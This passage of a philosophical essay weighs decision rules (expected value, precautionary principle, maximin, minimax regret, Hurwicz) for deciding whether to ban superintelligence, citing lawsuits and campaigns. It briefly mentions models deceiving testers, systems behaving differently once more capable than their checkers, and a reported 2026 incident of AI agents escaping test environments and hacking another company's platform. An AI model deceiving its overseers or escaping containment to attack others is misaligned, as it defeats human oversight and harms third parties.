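Friedman denied that Knightian uncertainty exists. He followed the statistician L. J. Savage, who held that a probability is a person's degree of belief and that the person's choices reveal it. Sunstein describes an urn of 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions. A player wins $1,000 for drawing a blue ball and loses $1,000 for drawing a green one. Someone who agrees to play for the money is acting as if at least half the balls are blue. In the same way, a government that follows the expected-value rule and bans superintelligence is acting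 as if the danger exceeds its break-even risk.

But the player's decision does not reveal what is in the urn. Elster's general point, which his Norway example illustrates, is that people can always come up with probabilities, but "we should not conclude that one ought rationally to act upon them". A probability inferred from a choice also comes too late to guide that choice. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* adds that a degree of belief is a sound basis for policy only if events can correct it. A weather forecaster can learn from a wrong forecast the next day, but nobody would survive human extinction to learn from it.

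Elster's argument is stronger, but Savage's approach is still useful for checking consistency. A minister who votes to ban superintelligence because the danger is high, and then funds a project to build it because the danger is negligible, has made a mistake whatever the true probability is.

### Amodei's objection

Amodei thinks the danger of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He says the right choices can make the risks very small. In November 2026 he rejected the picture of "grim cosmic dice", which treats the danger as a fixed quantity to be estimated, as the discussion so far has done. Irving is far more pessimistic but also thinks that human actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome.

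Amodei is right that choices affect the danger, but developers also need to know whether their choices worked. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1% if their precautions work and 50% if the precautions fail, and let *q* be the probability that the precautions work. The overall chance of extinction is *q* × 1% + (1 − *q*) × 50%, which is about 6% if *q* is 0.9 and about 45% if *q* is 0.1. If no test can show whether the precautions worked, developers don't know *q*, and they are nearly as uncertain about the danger as before.

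The objection does help them choose between building carefully and building carelessly. As long as the precautions do no harm, building carefully is at least as safe for any value of *q*, so they can prefer it without estimating *q*. Deciding whether to build at all is harder, because it depends on how small the danger becomes.

Developers can observe some failures, such as a model deceiving its testers, but seeing no failures is weaker evidence about safety, because a system might behave differently once it is more capable than the people checking it. *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* says that the companies' plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, says the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

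Amodei also writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on those who think AI can't be built safely. If no test can settle the question, evidence of danger may not arrive in time, and development will continue by default.

### Choosing a rule

Someone who has to decide can work through four steps:

1. **Fix the event, the time limit and the condition.** The figure needed is the chance of extinction, or of permanent loss of control, if people build superintelligence in a particular way. An estimate of anything else needs converting first.
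2. **Look for a number.** If past cases, a tested theory or a relevant forecasting record supports one, the expected-value rule is available. So is a fixed limit on how much danger to tolerate.
3. **Failing that, look for a range that evidence supports.** If the break-even risk lies outside the range, the expected-value rule still gives an answer. A fixed limit works in the same way. If the break-even risk or the limit falls inside the range, go to step 4.
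4. **Otherwise, use a rule that needs no probabilities.** Maximin and minimax regret both qualify, although the philosopher John Rawls recommended maximin only under special conditions. So do versions of the precautionary principle that ask only whether a threat is credible.

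## Applying the precautionary principle

People can apply the precautionary principle even when they have no usable probabilities. The philosopher Neil Manson, in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), points out that the principle's many versions share a structure. Each names a kind of damage, a level of evidence and a remedy, and requires the remedy once the evidence that an activity could cause the damage reaches that level. The versions differ mainly in how much action they allow uncertainty to justify.

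### Three versions

The *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) contains the weak version of the precautionary principle. Governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. Applied to superintelligence, this means that a government cannot refuse to act merely because nobody has proved the danger. It does not settle what the government should do. Safety tests, slower development and a ban might all qualify, and judging whether a ban is cost-effective still requires weighing the forgone benefits.

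Buchak (2019) writes in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* that, under the strong version of the precautionary principle, we must take serious measures to prevent serious harm if we cannot rule it out. Nobody can rule out a catastrophe from superintelligence. If the only way to prevent one is not to build superintelligence, the strong version requires a ban.

The third version shifts the burden of proof. SEHN's *Wingspread Statement*, which a group of scientists, officials and environmental campaigners agreed in 1998, places the burden on whoever proposes an activity, not on the public. Developers would have to show that superintelligence is safe before building it. The statement doesn't specify how strong the proof must be. Developers might one day meet a standard like the one in criminal trials, where prosecutors bear the burden of proof but don't have to provide certainty. If developers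 must provide certainty and that is impossible, they can never meet the standard. The statement also calls for examining all the alternatives, "including no action", so supporters of a ban have to consider its consequences.

The Rio Declaration does not bind states, and its precautionary principle covers only the environment. Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden nevertheless argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that this principle, combined with the right to life in human rights law, already obliges states to reduce the danger of extinction from AI. Even if they are right, a duty to regulate AI is much weaker than a duty to ban superintelligence. Patients who need new medicines could also appeal to the right to life.

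### Shifting the burden in practice

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Both conditions must hold, so even proof of safety would not be enough if the public remained opposed.

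In *The AI Ban We Need*, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, likewise argues for a ban on the grounds that no country, company or person knows how to control machines far more competent than humans. Miotti cites the recovery of the ozone layer as a precedent for quick international action. The comparison is limited because manufacturers found substitutes for the chemicals that destroyed ozone, so banning them cost fairly little, whereas some of the cures that superintelligence might find could have no substitute. By September 2026, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti was urging governments to act immediately and not wait for another warning shot.

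*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in Britain and the United States have introduced bills to ban superintelligence. More than 70 British lawmakers asked Andy Burnham to support the British bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

Campaigners have also gone to court. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, which would stop far more than superintelligence. They rely on a California law against unfair competition and say the companies endanger public health and interfere with property such as computer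 systems.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the AI companies know of no reliable way to control their systems. But plaintiffs in a civil case normally bear the burden of proof, so the nonprofits bringing the suit cannot win just by pointing out that nobody has proved AI safe. They also cite incidents. In July 2026, for example, hundreds of AI agents escaped from their test environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI took days to notice. Such incidents are evidence that developers cannot reliably contain today's systems, though none came close to a catastrophe.

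Two other legal actions come closer to shifting the burden. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), eight states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Florida wants a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. These demands have very different consequences if nobody can prove safety:

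| Who makes the demand | What developers need before going ahead | Could they go ahead without a proof of safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Yampolskiy | Proof of safety | No |
| Eight states suing OpenAI | The ability to ensure alignment | No, if "ensure" means certainty |
| Future of Life Institute | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Yes, if scientists accept weaker evidence |
| Florida | Outside oversight | Yes |

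After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. This is also a conditional halt, but the company itself decides when it has met the condition.

### If nobody can ever meet the condition

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think-tank, asks how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without first building it. If only tests on a real superintelligence will persuade scientists, a prohibition prevents the tests needed to lift it. According to Marketing AI Institute, Ball concludes that governments would have to set up an official institution to build the technology, which he considers the worst possible way to do it.

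Ball is right about direct tests, but other evidence is possible. Engineers can often tell that a bridge will stand before anyone builds it, because they have a good theory and many older bridges to check it against. Experiments on weaker AI systems might eventually support a similar theory for superintelligence. Nobody knows whether they will, so it is unclear whether the institute's first condition can be met.

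If superintelligence can't be shown safe, supporters of a conditional ban must either accept a permanent one, and defend the loss of all the benefits, or choose some other point at which to decide. *The Black Hole Challenge* (Munthe, 2019) explains why the second choice is difficult. People make every decision with incomplete knowledge, and must choose how much time and money to spend on learning more. With ordinary dangers they eventually stop, because deciding becomes more important than learning more. When the possible harm is extinction, one more study always seems worthwhile, so the investigation can use up every available resource.

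Munthe calls what people give up for safety the price of precaution. It includes the cost of the research, any danger the research creates and the benefits that arrive late. To show how to limit this price, he imagines ten options for a new technology, from using it immediately (option 0) to never using it (option 9), with each option in between involving more investigation than the last. If option 5 is good enough, options 1 to 4 are careless and options 6 to 9 become much harder to justify.

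"Good enough" is hard to define. Munthe says that if everyone already lived to 300, almost no extra danger would be worth accepting for a chance of living to 400 or 500. If the choice were between life expectancies of 30, 40 and 50, none of the options would be good enough. Global life expectancy today is about 73, so people could reasonably disagree about which case is closer to their own.

Munthe slightly prefers the more practical solution of setting end points in advance, even if they are somewhat arbitrary. He argues that people are reluctant to start vague, open-ended projects and equally reluctant to end projects they have started. A treaty could, for instance, halt work on superintelligence for 20 years, fund safety research, and require governments to decide at the end with whatever evidence they have. That would stop a temporary ban from becoming permanent by default. But the deadline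 would not make superintelligence safer, and governments would still need a rule for deciding.

### Does the principle forbid every option?

Sunstein is the best-known critic of the strong version, which he says forbids every option. For superintelligence, the objection goes like this:

1. Under the strong version, people must not choose an option that could cause serious harm unless they can rule that harm out.
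2. Building superintelligence could cause a catastrophe.
3. Not building it could leave millions of people to die of diseases it would have cured.
4. Nobody can rule out either harm.
5. The strong version therefore forbids both building and not building, but people must do one or the other.

Manson raises a similar problem for anyone who would act on the mere possibility of catastrophe. People can usually imagine a way for the remedy to end in catastrophe too. A ban on superintelligence might drive its development into secret laboratories that take fewer precautions, or leave humanity without its help against an engineered pandemic.

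A supporter of a ban could reject step 3 by arguing that disease, not the ban, would kill the patients. Many people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. But a government that blocked a working vaccine would still bear blame for the deaths, even though the virus caused them.

The philosopher Daniel Steel answers the objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) by requiring precautions to be proportional, which means they must meet tests of consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution not also count against it. Efficiency requires people to prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

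Whether a ban passes the consistency test depends on which damage the principle covers. If it covers "millions of deaths", both building and banning could cause the damage, so the principle cannot support a ban. The same is true of "the death of nearly everyone alive today", because without much better medicine, ageing and disease will eventually kill almost all of them. If the principle covers only human extinction, a ban can pass unless humanity could credibly go extinct without superintelligence. Bostrom thinks other technologies could cause extinction, while Nielsen thinks superintelligence would bring those technologies sooner. A consistent version of the principle can therefore support a ban, but supporters still need an ethical argument for counting extinction and leaving out the other deaths.

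Efficiency favours narrow bans over broad ones. UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* points out that none of AI's benefits so far required superintelligence, so a narrow ban could preserve them. Munthe objects that efficiency requires people to achieve protection with as little sacrifice as possible but doesn't determine how much protection they should seek.

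A second reply is to ignore any harm that falls below some threshold of plausibility. This rules out the more far-fetched stories that Manson's objection allows, but both main harms here, extinction and forgone benefits, would pass it. Regulators often treat a one-in-a-million danger as negligible, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction is 3,800 times that. It is also plausible that superintelligence would cure diseases. Munthe adds that any such threshold is arbitrary and fits badly with the main reason for worrying about extinction, that even a small chance of so large a harm matters.

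The more promising reply is that extinction is irreversible, whereas governments can lift a ban. The patients who die during a ban are lost for good, of course, but the survivors can still change their minds. This gives a reason to put more weight on extinction, as long as the ban really can end. It therefore supports a temporary halt much better than the permanent ban Yampolskiy wants, and it gives little support to a conditional ban whose condition nobody can meet. (Gardiner has a different solution, which is to restrict the principle to situations where maximin makes sense.)

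### One model or the whole series

Developers are likely to approach superintelligence through many models, each a little more capable than the last. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that the principle then has different implications depending on whether people judge each model separately or all of them together.

Suppose the principle applies once the chance of extinction reaches 1%, and each new model carries a 0.1% chance of causing it. No single model reaches the threshold, and each brings large benefits, so Vredenburgh thinks the principle would probably require developers to go ahead. But over 100 models the chance of extinction is about 9.5% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), so applying the principle to the whole series would favor caution. Nothing in the principle determines whether to apply it to each model or to the series.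 Vredenburgh expects politicians to take the shorter-term view, as they have with climate change.

For a government, it makes more sense to judge the series of models as a whole than each model alone, because a law that permits every model adding 0.1% to the risk in effect permits all 100. A company deciding whether to release its next model has more excuse for looking at that model alone, since it doesn't control what its rivals release. Judging the series also means adding up the benefits of all 100 models, so it does not automatically favour a ban.

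Some dangers appear only at the level of the whole system. Vredenburgh compares them to a financial crisis, in which banks run down their reserves for years without obvious harm until a shock makes many of them fail together. If institutions come to depend on AI in a similar way, testing one model at a time could miss the danger. Waiting for an accident to persuade the public is risky, because the accident would have to be bad enough to bring about a ban without being the catastrophe itself. A regulator who deliberately allowed lax safety in the hope of causing such an accident would also be using the victims as a mere means.

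### A conflict with other principles of rational choice

One way around Sunstein's objection is to compare how dangerous the options are, without requiring any of them to be safe. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson examined a version of the principle that works this way. People should prefer the option less likely to have a fatal outcome, and rank two options equally if they are equally likely to have one. By this rule, it is better not to build superintelligence whenever building it makes extinction more likely, no matter how many cures are lost.

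Peterson proved that the rule conflicts with other principles of rational choice. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves a more general result that makes the conflict easier to see. It needs just one other principle, called covariance: other things being equal, an option is better if its worse outcomes are less likely. Imagine two designs for a superintelligence:

| Design | Chance of extinction | Chance of small benefits | Chance of large benefits |
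|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Covariance requires developers to choose B. But the precautionary rule makes both designs equally acceptable because they are equally likely to cause extinction, so no one can follow both principles.

The obvious way to repair the rule is to let benefits break ties, and Stewart accepts that supporters of precaution might drop the part about equal chances. Peterson has a second theorem, which Stewart also generalises, for a version of the rule without that part. Even the repaired rule looks extreme, because cutting the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.9999% would still take priority over any benefit, however large.

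The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied in 2017 that Peterson's assumptions exclude the cases where people most need the principle, because they cannot compare all the probabilities or all the values at stake. Stewart's example of such a case is whether slowing AI research would help prevent human extinction or delay great improvements in millions of lives. Stewart's theorems allow for gaps in both kinds of comparison, and the conflict remains. So a supporter cannot rescue this version just by saying that the probabilities are unknown. The result does not affect the weak version, because that version does not rank options.

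### Deriving precaution from expected value

Some economists have tried to derive precaution from the expected-value rule itself. The best-known attempt is Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", from a 2009 paper on climate change.

The first is that losses hurt more than equal gains help. Suppose that the value of consuming an amount *C* is −1/*C*. Someone who starts with *C* = 1 gains at most 1 unit of value, even from unlimited wealth, but loses 9 units if consumption falls to 0.1. As consumption approaches zero, the loss grows without limit.

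The second is that people have too little data to rule out extreme outcomes, so the probabilities fall only slowly as the outcomes get worse. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance of losing 3 units of value, a 1/4 chance of losing 9, a 1/8 chance of losing 27, and so on. The expected loss is 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375 + …, which is infinite. If the chances were instead 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, the expected loss would be 3.

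In Weitzman's model, there is no upper limit on how much people should give up today to secure a little extra consumption in the future. This conclusion does not depend on the exact probability of any disaster, as long as the probabilities fall slowly enough as disasters become more severe.

Weitzman's theorem applies only if the possible losses are unlimited. The deaths of all 8.2 billion people would be an enormous but finite loss, and at a 10% chance of extinction the expected loss is 820 million lives. The loss would be infinite only if people counted something like an unlimited number of future lives. Weitzman accepted that capping the worst loss makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends heavily on where the cap is set.

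The derivation also fails if benefits are unlimited. In the example, gains can never exceed 1 unit, so they cannot offset an infinite loss. People who value every extra year of life equally put no such cap on gains. If superintelligence might bring benefits of 3, 9, 27 and so on with the same slowly falling probabilities, the expected benefit is infinite too. Subtracting one infinity from the other gives no definite answer, so the expected-value rule can no longer determine whether to build. Weitzman's argument for precaution therefore depends on an ethical assumption that gains have a limit and losses do not.

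*Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) takes a different approach, based on the chance to learn. In its model, people decide how much to consume of something that may do lasting damage, and later find out how harmful it is. The prospect of learning has two opposite effects. People can be less careful now because they will be able to adjust later, but they also have a reason to keep their options open. They become more careful overall only if their "prudence", the tendency to save more when the future is less certain, is more than twice as strong as their aversion to risk. So even in this model, uncertainty doesn't always justify precaution. The risk of extinction strengthens the case for precaution, since nobody would be left to adjust afterwards. But there is no point in waiting to learn if no future evidence could change the decision.

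Buchak changes the expected-value rule so that worse outcomes can receive extra weight. Suppose law school offers a 99% chance of a career worth 1, music school offers a 10% chance of a career worth 10, and failure is worth 0 in both cases. Music school has the slightly higher expected value, 1 against 0.99. A cautious person might square the chances of success, which gives 0.1 for music school and about 0.98 for law school, and so choose law school. Buchak considers both attitudes to risk reasonable, but argues that policymakers who do not know people's attitudes should presume the most cautious reasonable one.

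Squaring the chance of success in Bostrom's table lowers the break-even risk from about 97% to about 83%, because building is then better only if the chance of success is above 17% (0.17² × 1,400 ≈ 40). Raising the chance of success to the fifth power lowers the break-even risk to about 51%. So on Bostrom's figures for people alive today, even considerable caution would not rule out building at a 10% chance of extinction. Ruling it out would take a far more extreme weighting. The limit of such weightings is maximin, which gives all the weight to the worst outcome.

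## Applying maximin and other rules that need no probabilities

Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes. In Bostrom's table, building superintelligence could leave people alive today with 0 more years of life, while never building it leaves them with 40, so maximin favours never building it. This would be true even if success brought a million years instead of 1,400. It would also be true if people had only one year left without superintelligence, because one year is better than none.

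To use maximin, people only have to rank the outcomes from worst to best. They don't need to know how likely each outcome is or how much better one is than another. But ignoring this information can lead to bad decisions.

### Harsanyi's case against maximin

The economist John Harsanyi gives the standard example in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975). A New Yorker has two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job, they have to fly there the next day.

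| Choice | If the plane crashes | If the plane lands safely |
|---|---|---|
| New York job | Alive, with a poor job | Alive, with a poor job |
| Chicago job | Dead | Alive, with an excellent job |

The choice has the same structure as Bostrom's table. Maximin favours the New York job however small the chance of a plane crash, whereas a sensible rule should favour Chicago once that chance is small enough. Harsanyi points out that anyone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. He accepts that it sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but says this happens only when maximising expected value would turn out about as well.

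The example is convincing against using maximin in everyday life but weaker against using it for superintelligence, because airlines have records of millions of flights and there are no records of past superintelligences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Harsanyi advises people who know nothing about the probabilities to treat the possibilities as equally likely. In Bostrom's table, that gives building an expected value of 700 years (0.5 × 1,400), far more than the 40 for never building. The method is arbitrary, since the result can depend on how people divide up the outcomes, but here the division would rarely matter. If people listed only one way for superintelligence to succeed, they would have to list at least 35 equally likely ways for it to kill everyone before never building came out ahead.

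### Rawls's conditions

Harsanyi was criticising Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice. Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. He thinks maximin is a reasonable guide for them, but agrees that it is a poor rule in general. It becomes plausible when three conditions hold:

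- People cannot estimate the probabilities, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
- They care very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin assures them.
- The options that maximin rejects have outcomes they could hardly accept.

Rawls also describes a choice between option A, which pays either 0 or *n*, and option B, which pays either 1/*n* or 1. Maximin favours B for every *n* above 0, but Rawls says that refusing A becomes irrational once *n* is large enough. If *n* is 1,000, B guarantees only 0.001 and pays at most 1, while A might pay 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that B would still be the right choice for someone who needed that 0.001 to stay alive. Whether maximin is sensible therefore depends on what the numbers stand for.

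Gardiner uses Rawls's conditions to defend a precautionary principle in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Critics say people could invoke it against any activity over any fanciful worry. Gardiner answers that it applies only when Rawls's conditions hold and the threat is realistic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, his everyday example is insurance. A homeowner loses little by paying the premium and could hardly bear to lose the house.

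*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions about precaution, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation match them better. Even if so, maximin could still be reasonable where Gardiner's conditions hold. In practice, though, people may misjudge whether they hold. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops met them, and Elster recommended maximin for nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date.

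### Does superintelligence meet the conditions?

Rawls's condition about probabilities looks easy to meet, because published estimates of the chance of extinction run from 0.38% to 50% and none rests on a tested theory or a record of similar cases. Rawls adds that people should be especially wary of shaky probabilities when a decision is fundamental and they must justify it to others, as is the case here. Anyone who can defend a range of probabilities meets the condition only in part. But Rawls later said that this condition plays a minor role and that the other two are crucial.

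Human extinction is an outcome people could hardly accept. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons argue that the people in Rawls's thought experiment would care greatly about preventing it, because no generation would want earlier ones to have followed principles that threatened its existence. Porter and Gibbons treat permanent worldwide oppression the same way, so a loss of control that people survive could also be an outcome they could hardly accept.

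However, the minimum that maximin guarantees must itself be acceptable, and the 40 years in Bostrom's table is an average. A patient with a year to live could hardly accept never building superintelligence, because following maximin would mean giving up any chance of a cure to protect one year of life.

The most contested condition is that people care little about the gains. Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, calls it contentious even for global warming. He imagines that the world could rule out catastrophic climate change and guarantee everyone a decent life by accepting a two-year delay in its luxury goods. Those goods might be worth a vast sum, yet people could reasonably care little about the delay. Some benefits of superintelligence are like this, such as extra income for people who are already rich. But cures for cancer and dementia are not luxuries, and Bostrom's 1,360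 extra years of life are 34 times the years people would otherwise have left.

We can test the condition by asking whether someone would give up much for the extra years if there were no danger in getting them. People who are content with a normal lifespan, or who expect a very long life to be tedious, would not, so maximin may be reasonable for them, at least if they feel the same way about their children's lives. But someone who would accept a risky operation to gain ten years does care about such gains. Many patients accept operations like that, so the condition probably fails for a large share of people.

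It is also unclear how good the assured minimum has to be. Kaufman (2013) reports in *A Satisfactory Minimum Conception of Justice* that critics find Rawls's account of it imprecise. There is no agreement on how many years of life are enough.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to hold when some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. A person could then long for 1,400 years of life and still refuse to risk extinction to get them. But in Bostrom's table, extinction counts as a loss of 40 years per person, which larger gains can easily outweigh. Supporters of maximin would have to argue that extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, perhaps because it also prevents all future lives.

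Defenders of Rawls also reply to Harsanyi that the people in Rawls's thought experiment choose once and for all, whereas someone who makes a poor everyday choice can usually recover and choose again. Building a superintelligence that kills everyone would be just as final. But like other arguments from irreversibility, this reply supports a temporary halt better than a permanent ban.

### Sunstein's objections

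In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls maximin "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, though he thinks it may make sense under Knightian uncertainty. In his 2024 essay, he examines several objections to using it even under such uncertainty and does not accept all of them.

One objection is that Rawls's conditions make the rule trivial. If people can remove a danger of catastrophe for a dollar, they obviously should, and they don't need a theory to see that. Sunstein considers this a problem because precautions in real disputes usually mean giving up a lot. He says that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also sacrifice "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". Gardiner replies that a cost can be huge in dollars and still unimportant compared with what it protects. That is a good answer when precautions delay luxury goods, but not when they delay a cure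 for a fatal disease.

Economists have also objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Suppose option A has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. Option B has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin favours B, which seems absurd. Sunstein rejects this objection because the example supplies probabilities, and under Knightian uncertainty there are none. He accepts a version of the objection for bounded uncertainty. If people know that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin still ignores how small that chance is.

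Maximin also ignores what Sunstein calls "miracles", extraordinarily good outcomes with a low or unknown probability. He treats them as a reason to be cautious about bans, not as a refutation of maximin. Suppose that, compared with banning a new technology, allowing it could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cost $10 million. Maximin favours the ban. If a $10 million loss is minor, Sunstein would consider the opposite rule, maximax, which picks the option with the best possible outcome. Superintelligence might well produce a miracle, but its worst case is far too serious to justify using maximax.

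Avoiding one danger can also create others. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, as well as other serious hazards, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it follows maximin, it might spend everything on preventing one catastrophe and have nothing left for the likely hazards. He concludes that maximin has little appeal here. A ban on superintelligence could similarly leave people without help against other threats.

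He recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people lose by avoiding it. People can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. In his view, maximin makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case, the possible gains do not differ hugely, and following the rule does not cause extremely large losses. On Bostrom's main figures, building superintelligence meets only the first condition. If success would bring just 20 extra years, the case for maximin is much stronger, because people would be risking 40 years to gain 20.

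Sunstein still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as an example. Such measures need not include a permanent ban. He also notes that when researchers asked people how to distribute goods, most preferred the highest average with a guaranteed minimum for everyone, over either the highest average alone or Rawls's priority for the worst off. A similar rule for superintelligence would forbid any real chance of extinction, which would leave no one to receive the minimum, but would allow lesser dangers that maximin forbids.

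### When not building could also end in extinction

Maximin favours never building only if the worst case of not building is better than extinction. Bostrom denies that a world without superintelligence is a risk-free baseline. Porter and Gibbons cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century is about one in six. That figure includes the danger from AI, but maximin depends only on whether the other dangers are possible, not on how likely they are.

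Suppose there might be an engineered pandemic that would kill everyone unless a successful superintelligence stopped it. The table then needs four columns:

| Choice | AI would succeed, no pandemic | AI would fail, no pandemic | AI would succeed, pandemic | AI would fail, pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 1,400 | 0 | 1,400 | 0 |
| Never build | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Both options now have a worst outcome of 0, so maximin favors neither. The same tie arises if a country decides not to build but a rival's superintelligence could still kill everyone. The tie requires only that this be possible, although how likely rivals are to build matters a great deal under other rules.

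When the worst-off people in two societies are equally badly off, Rawls compares the second-worst-off, and so on until he finds a difference. The same rule can be used to compare outcomes. From worst to best, the outcomes of building are 0, 0, 1,400 and 1,400, and those of never building are 0, 0, 40 and 40. They first differ in third place, where building is better, so even this cautious rule favours building. If superintelligence could not stop the pandemic, the outcomes of building would be 0, 0, 0 and 1,400, and the rule would favour never building.

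Supporters of maximin can try to avoid the tie by using Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic. They would have to argue that extinction from superintelligence is a credible threat and extinction from a pandemic is not. As Sunstein points out, dismissing an outcome as unrealistic means judging its probability, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary. Extinction from a rival's superintelligence is even harder to dismiss, because if one country's system could kill everyone, so could another's. An effective worldwide ban would remove that threat, but maximin cannot justify one country stopping its work alone.

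### Minimax regret

Minimax regret gives weight to forgone benefits as well as to disasters. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best choice for how things turn out. If superintelligence would go well, people who never build it get 40 years of life when they could have had 1,400, so their regret is 1,360 years. If it would fail, people who build it lose the 40 years they could have had, so their regret is 40 years.

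| Choice | Regret if superintelligence would go well | Regret if it would fail | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Never build | 1,360 | 0 | 1,360 |

The rule favours building, because its largest regret is smaller than that of never building. If success brings only 60 more years of life, the largest regret from never building falls to 20 years, and the rule favours never building. The two options tie at 80 years, twice the 40 that people have without superintelligence. Amodei's prediction of a 150-year lifespan would give people alive today about 120 more years on average, so the rule would favour building.

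Maximin needs only a ranking of the outcomes, but minimax regret also depends on how far apart they are. Minimax regret would give a different answer if people valued their first 40 years much more than later ones, or if the table included future generations.

Philosophers and economists disagree about whether maximin or minimax regret better expresses precaution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake but would harm animals that drink from it. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12, compared with −17 if people add the chemical and the lake dies anyway. Minimax regret favours adding it, because the regret is 5 if the treatment was needless, but 7 if people do nothing and the lake dies when they could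 have saved it.

Hansson defends maximin because he thinks taking precautions means avoiding the worst outcome. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Deciding which rule deserves the name "precautionary" cannot settle whether to build superintelligence, because people would still need a reason to follow that rule.

### Hurwicz's rule

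The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between considering only the worst case and only the best. People choose a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for the best outcome, give the remaining 1 − *w* to the worst, and pick the option with the highest total. In Bostrom's table, building scores *w* × 1,400 + (1 − *w*) × 0, and the option of never building scores 40 for any *w*. Building scores higher if *w* is above 40/1,400, or about 3%.

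Someone who gives 95% of the weight to the worst case would therefore still favour building. If success brings only 60 years, *w* must be above 67% (40/60), so only a fairly optimistic person would build. If a pandemic could kill everyone in a world without superintelligence, never building scores *w* × 40, and building scores higher for any *w* above zero.

### Why the rules disagree

Stewart lists maximin, minimax regret and, in certain settings, Hurwicz's rule as conservative ways of choosing. Yet they can give opposite answers about superintelligence. In Bostrom's simple table, each also gives the same answer as the expected-value rule would with a particular chance of success:

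| Rule | If success brings 1,400 years | If success brings 60 years | Equivalent chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Never build | Never build | 0% |
| Minimax regret | Build | Never build | 50% |
| Hurwicz's rule | Build if *w* is above 3% | Build if *w* is above 67% | *w* |
| Maximax | Build | Build | 100% |

Minimax regret gives the same answer here as an expected-value test with a 50% chance of success. If success brings *S* years, minimax regret favours building when *S* − 40 is greater than 40, and the expected-value test favours it when *S*/2 is greater than 40. Both require *S* to be greater than 80. The match is exact only because the table is so simple, but it shows that these rules still give failure a weight, which is set in advance and without evidence about superintelligence.

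Two people can therefore agree on every figure in the table, admit that they don't know the probabilities, and still disagree about whether to build. Not knowing the odds is not enough to justify a ban, because someone who follows minimax regret and wants to build doesn't know them either. Supporters of a ban also need a reason to give the worst case nearly all the weight. Elster recommends planning for the worst when the probabilities are unknown, but only if the options' best outcomes are equally good, and here they are 1,400 years and 40 years.

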